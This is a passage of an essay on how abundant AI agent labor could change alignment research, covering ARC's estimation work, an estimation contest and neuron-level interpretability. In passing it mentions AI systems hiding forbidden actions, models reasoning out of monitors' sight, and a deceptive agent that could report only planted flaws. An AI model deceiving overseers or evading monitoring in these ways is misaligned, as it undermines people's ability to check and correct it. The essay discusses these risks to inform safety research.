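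Other work is worth more if people do it early. Ord's examples are choosing a better overall direction, building lasting skills, and recruiting people who will do more work later. He also mentions research with many steps that must be done in order, but he is least certain about this example. The business examples he knew of suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead.

Abundant AI labor changes how much each of these reasons matters. Recruiting more researchers matters less if anyone can soon hire thousands of agents. Choosing a direction still matters, because agents could do an enormous amount of work on the wrong question. Long sequences of steps matter more than they did when Ord wrote, since a funder will be able to buy almost any amount of labor later but won't be able to recover the time lost by starting late.

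Ord added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific research early, even if it would probably be cheaper later. If a danger arrives sooner than expected, people will have done little work on it, so each additional hour will have mattered more. The prospect of cheap agents strengthens this argument if the danger might arrive before the agents do, because an hour of work done now would then be one of relatively few.

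## Which alignment research would cheap labor sustain?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and it may have to succeed soon. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on theory, describes the goal as training powerful models to be helpful and honest. Its head, Paul Christiano, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers don't slow down. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system, and he hopes that AIs will find the solution along the way (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Much then depends on which research those AIs can do.

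The table compares five kinds of alignment research. The ratings are my own rough judgments, not measurements.

| Research | What more agents could do | Experiment compute | How researchers recognize progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas that predict a network's behavior | Work on many types of network at once | Little | Automatic score, plus expert judgment |
| Turning vague ideas about explanation into exact problems | Propose definitions and attack them | Almost none | Expert judgment |
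| Complete explanations of tiny models | Try a great many explanations | Almost none | Automatic score |
| Study of individual neurons | Describe and test thousands of neurons | Moderate | Predictions that researchers can test |
| Experiments on training methods | Write, run and analyze the tests | Moderate for small models, large for leading ones | Score on a practice problem |

Only the last of these can get as expensive as the two engineers' $40 million training run. The rest mostly use labor and expert judgment, so cheap agents should make them much cheaper to continue. It is less certain that anyone could tell whether the research was working.

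### Predicting a network without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes takes far too long if they are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which would take about 3 million runs.

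ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that a method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as random testing. With N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, and the structural method has to match that in about the same computing time.

It also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it can't assume untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the method then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method with no explanation for those results has to give an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 when n is large. This seems perverse, but the rule matters because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tested.

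ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which makes progress harder to recognize. An early version of the principle allowed the explanation of a network to contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, May 2026) reports a method that beats sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network, with random weights. Hilton compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. ARC's results on tiny trained models suggest the same. The largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters (Hilton, 2026, *AlgZoo*). ARC put substantial effort into understanding the next model, which has 432 parameters and is trained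 to find the second-largest number in a list, but failed.

These tiny models seem ideal subjects for cheap research labor. Experiments on them cost almost nothing, and a computer can check whether an explanation predicts a model's accuracy as well as sampling does. Hilton would consider such an explanation of the 432-parameter model a major breakthrough.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the researcher Michael Winer calls the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on new types of network "extremely parallelizable" and suggests giving pieces of it to academics in different fields. More agents would help much less with other parts of the program. ARC needs to identify the structure that training adds to a network, and it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.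 ARC would also like to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state that as a precise conjecture. Agents could help look for one, but they can't prove it until it has been stated.

ARC's history suggests that a clearer goal can matter more than extra staff. *Competing with sampling* describes 2025 as ARC's fastest year of theoretical progress since at least 2022, and attributes most of this to adopting the goal of beating random sampling.

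### A conjecture that AI disproved

ARC tried to get around the missing definition with a stronger conjecture. Suppose we add up the squared errors of random sampling with one run, two runs, three runs and so on. With a variance of 1, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit, although very slowly: the first million terms add up to only about 14.4. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always keeps this total finite, which would make it slightly better than sampling. If so, researchers might have been able to find mechanistic methods just by searching for ones with a finite total. That is an exact property, and AI systems are much better at working with exact properties.

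Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) spent about six months on the research in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* and found methods with a finite total for several problems. Just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample makes the main conjecture very likely false, and ARC has mostly closed this line of research.

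In this case, AI labor ended a slow research direction, probably rightly. A counterexample is a much better reason to stop than another year without results, because it shows that the hoped-for result doesn't exist. Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample only slightly lowers their confidence in the matching sampling principle itself.

They also say that spending about a person-year on this was a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the start. They think ARC should have waited, because AI systems would predictably have had a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon. ARC is now putting more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure so that it can use more capable AI when it arrives, which means cheap labor has moved its people toward the work that is hardest to score.

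### What a scored contest produced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also opened part of its program to the public. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to predict the average outputs of random networks within a compute limit, and encouraged them to use AI. ARC was excited that people could make progress on some of its core problems by improving a score. It was less sure that it could learn anything general from entries written mostly by AI.

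The participant jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311 in the first phase, reviewed what other entrants had published about their methods. In nearly all the late write-ups, AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. The entrants produced proofs, careful negative results and audits of one another's work in a few weeks, which is a lot of research for $50,000 in prizes.

But the best documented methods mostly ran the network on cleverly chosen inputs, while ARC was hoping for formulas that avoid sampling. The score also gave people a reason to keep their methods secret. One entrant found 864 entries that had scored better, almost all of them undocumented. Some people tuned their methods to the 50 public test networks, which were unusually easy. The organizers also removed two implausibly good scores from the top of the leaderboard.

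The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had prepared for this with a separate prize, which it awards at its own discretion to the method that most improves its understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and AI-written code that nobody can decipher. This seems a sensible way to use a score without relying on it entirely, but it requires someone at ARC to read the entries.

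The entrants also found a good way to decide whether a direction is worth continuing. One team took the standard formula method and replaced its approximations with the true values, which they could compute because they had built the test themselves. Even this perfect version would have finished about fifth. This check measures how good a method could become, so poor early results wouldn't count against a slow direction. But it requires the true values, which researchers often have for practice problems but rarely for real ones.

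Even that result applied only to one shape of network. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. In jamesrahenry's own comparison, formulas and sampling performed almost equally well at that shape, and formulas did better on wider and shallower networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists the later networks as 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which should favor formulas if that comparison is right. A manager who had judged ARC's approach by the first leaderboard could have dropped it because of an arbitrary choice of test.

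### The return to individual neurons

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model works internally. Early researchers tried to work out what activated individual neurons, units that each compute a number from the signals they receive. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. If that was right, there was little point in describing neurons one at a time. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, additional models trained to separate a network's activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

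Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata found that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review). Flaws in InceptionV1's design had also made its last layers confusing, and weak tools made them look worse. With ordinary design improvements and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

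Others had begun to reconsider neurons. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that explaining a language model's behavior takes no more neurons than it does sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic then retested the main objections by looking at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it contributed "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

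So researchers seem to have left neurons because results made them look hopeless, and returned when later results made them look better. None of these works attributes the long gap to a shortage of labor or compute. The "John" neuron is in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model that Meta released in 2024, so people could have examined it sooner without many chips.

Cheap labor might have shortened the gap if somebody had set the research direction aside but retested it on each new model. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues' agents cost, an agent could spend ten minutes on each of 300 neurons for $1,100. If 90% had one clear meaning, the estimate would usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of the true share. But agents that repeated the old test would have repeated its mistake faster, because older automated descriptions covered only what activates a neuron. The description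 of the "John" neuron, for example, didn't mention John. The agents would have had to examine what each neuron contributes.

Labor matters more now that work on this direction has resumed. Cammarata wants to test explanations with large numbers of agents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used agents to write descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions, for example by using them to predict when a neuron would be active. Such tests are important because an agent can write a plausible description of almost anything.

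It is too early to say that the return was right. The *Media Monitor* summary also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that ARC's Hilton says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needs to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Agents could read twenty times as many neurons, but understanding how they all interact may be much harder.

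Researchers can at least check whether neurons are useful before they understand a whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons need no extra training, which saves compute. These results are good intermediate signals for near-term safety tools, but weaker evidence about whether anyone will ever fully explain a large model.

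### Experiments on training methods

Wen and colleagues' nine agents worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. This training stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $17,600, which a small charity could afford.

The experimenters could score methods automatically because they knew the right answers. People supervising a superintelligence wouldn't have those answers, so a method could score well on the practice problem and still fail in real use. To learn more, researchers would have to test the best methods on other tasks and on larger models, and those tests become more expensive as the models grow. Cheap labor therefore helps more with finding promising methods than with showing that they work in real use.

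### Would agents gather around the scores?

The worry that AI will draw research toward problems whose solutions can be scored applies to alignment too. ARC's failed conjecture shows how strong the attraction is, since part of the conjecture's appeal was that it would have turned a vague goal into one that AI could pursue.

The optimistic reply is that agents are cheap enough to work on several unfashionable agendas at once. Suppose a funder assigns five agents to each of ten agendas, and each agent works 2,000 hours a year. At $22 an hour, that costs $2.2 million a year. If each agenda also needs an expert for one day a week, the ten agendas need the equivalent of two full-time experts.

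Two experts may be harder to find than $2.2 million. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what exactly to align a model to. Winer says that working on it productively requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and at least a decent understanding of the wider field, a combination few people have. A funder with only one such person could support only five agendas, however many agents were available.

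More capable AI also creates urgent work for the same experts. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on a long-term plan to fully understand neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the team needs other ways to monitor them. Lindsey's reasons are about how soon the results are needed, not the cost of labor. The change may well be right, but it shows that a long-horizon bet can lose researchers just as AI labor becomes abundant.

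### Judging ideas that have no score

ARC can judge ideas without running experiments by looking for any plausible story about how they eventually fail. Agents could do a lot of this. Suppose researchers have 100 proposals, two of them sound, and agents find a fatal flaw in 95% of the unsound ones but wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. On average, about seven proposals would remain for the experts, and roughly one in four of those would be sound.

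This could also eliminate good long-horizon bets. ARC acknowledges that its method may miss strategies that work only because of an important feature of realistic models. An agent can easily describe how an unfinished idea might fail, but the idea's supporters may need years to show that it doesn't. If the agents wrongly rejected half of the sound proposals, the experts would on average see only one of the two, and nobody would have a reason to look for the other.

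Alignment researchers also have to ask whether they can trust the agents. When OpenAI's model disproved ARC's conjecture, ARC could check the counterexample in Lean, so it didn't have to trust the model. If an agent reports that it looked for flaws in a safety plan and found none, researchers have nothing comparable to check. They could plant known flaws in some plans and count how many the agent reports, but a deceptive agent might recognize the planted flaws and report only those.
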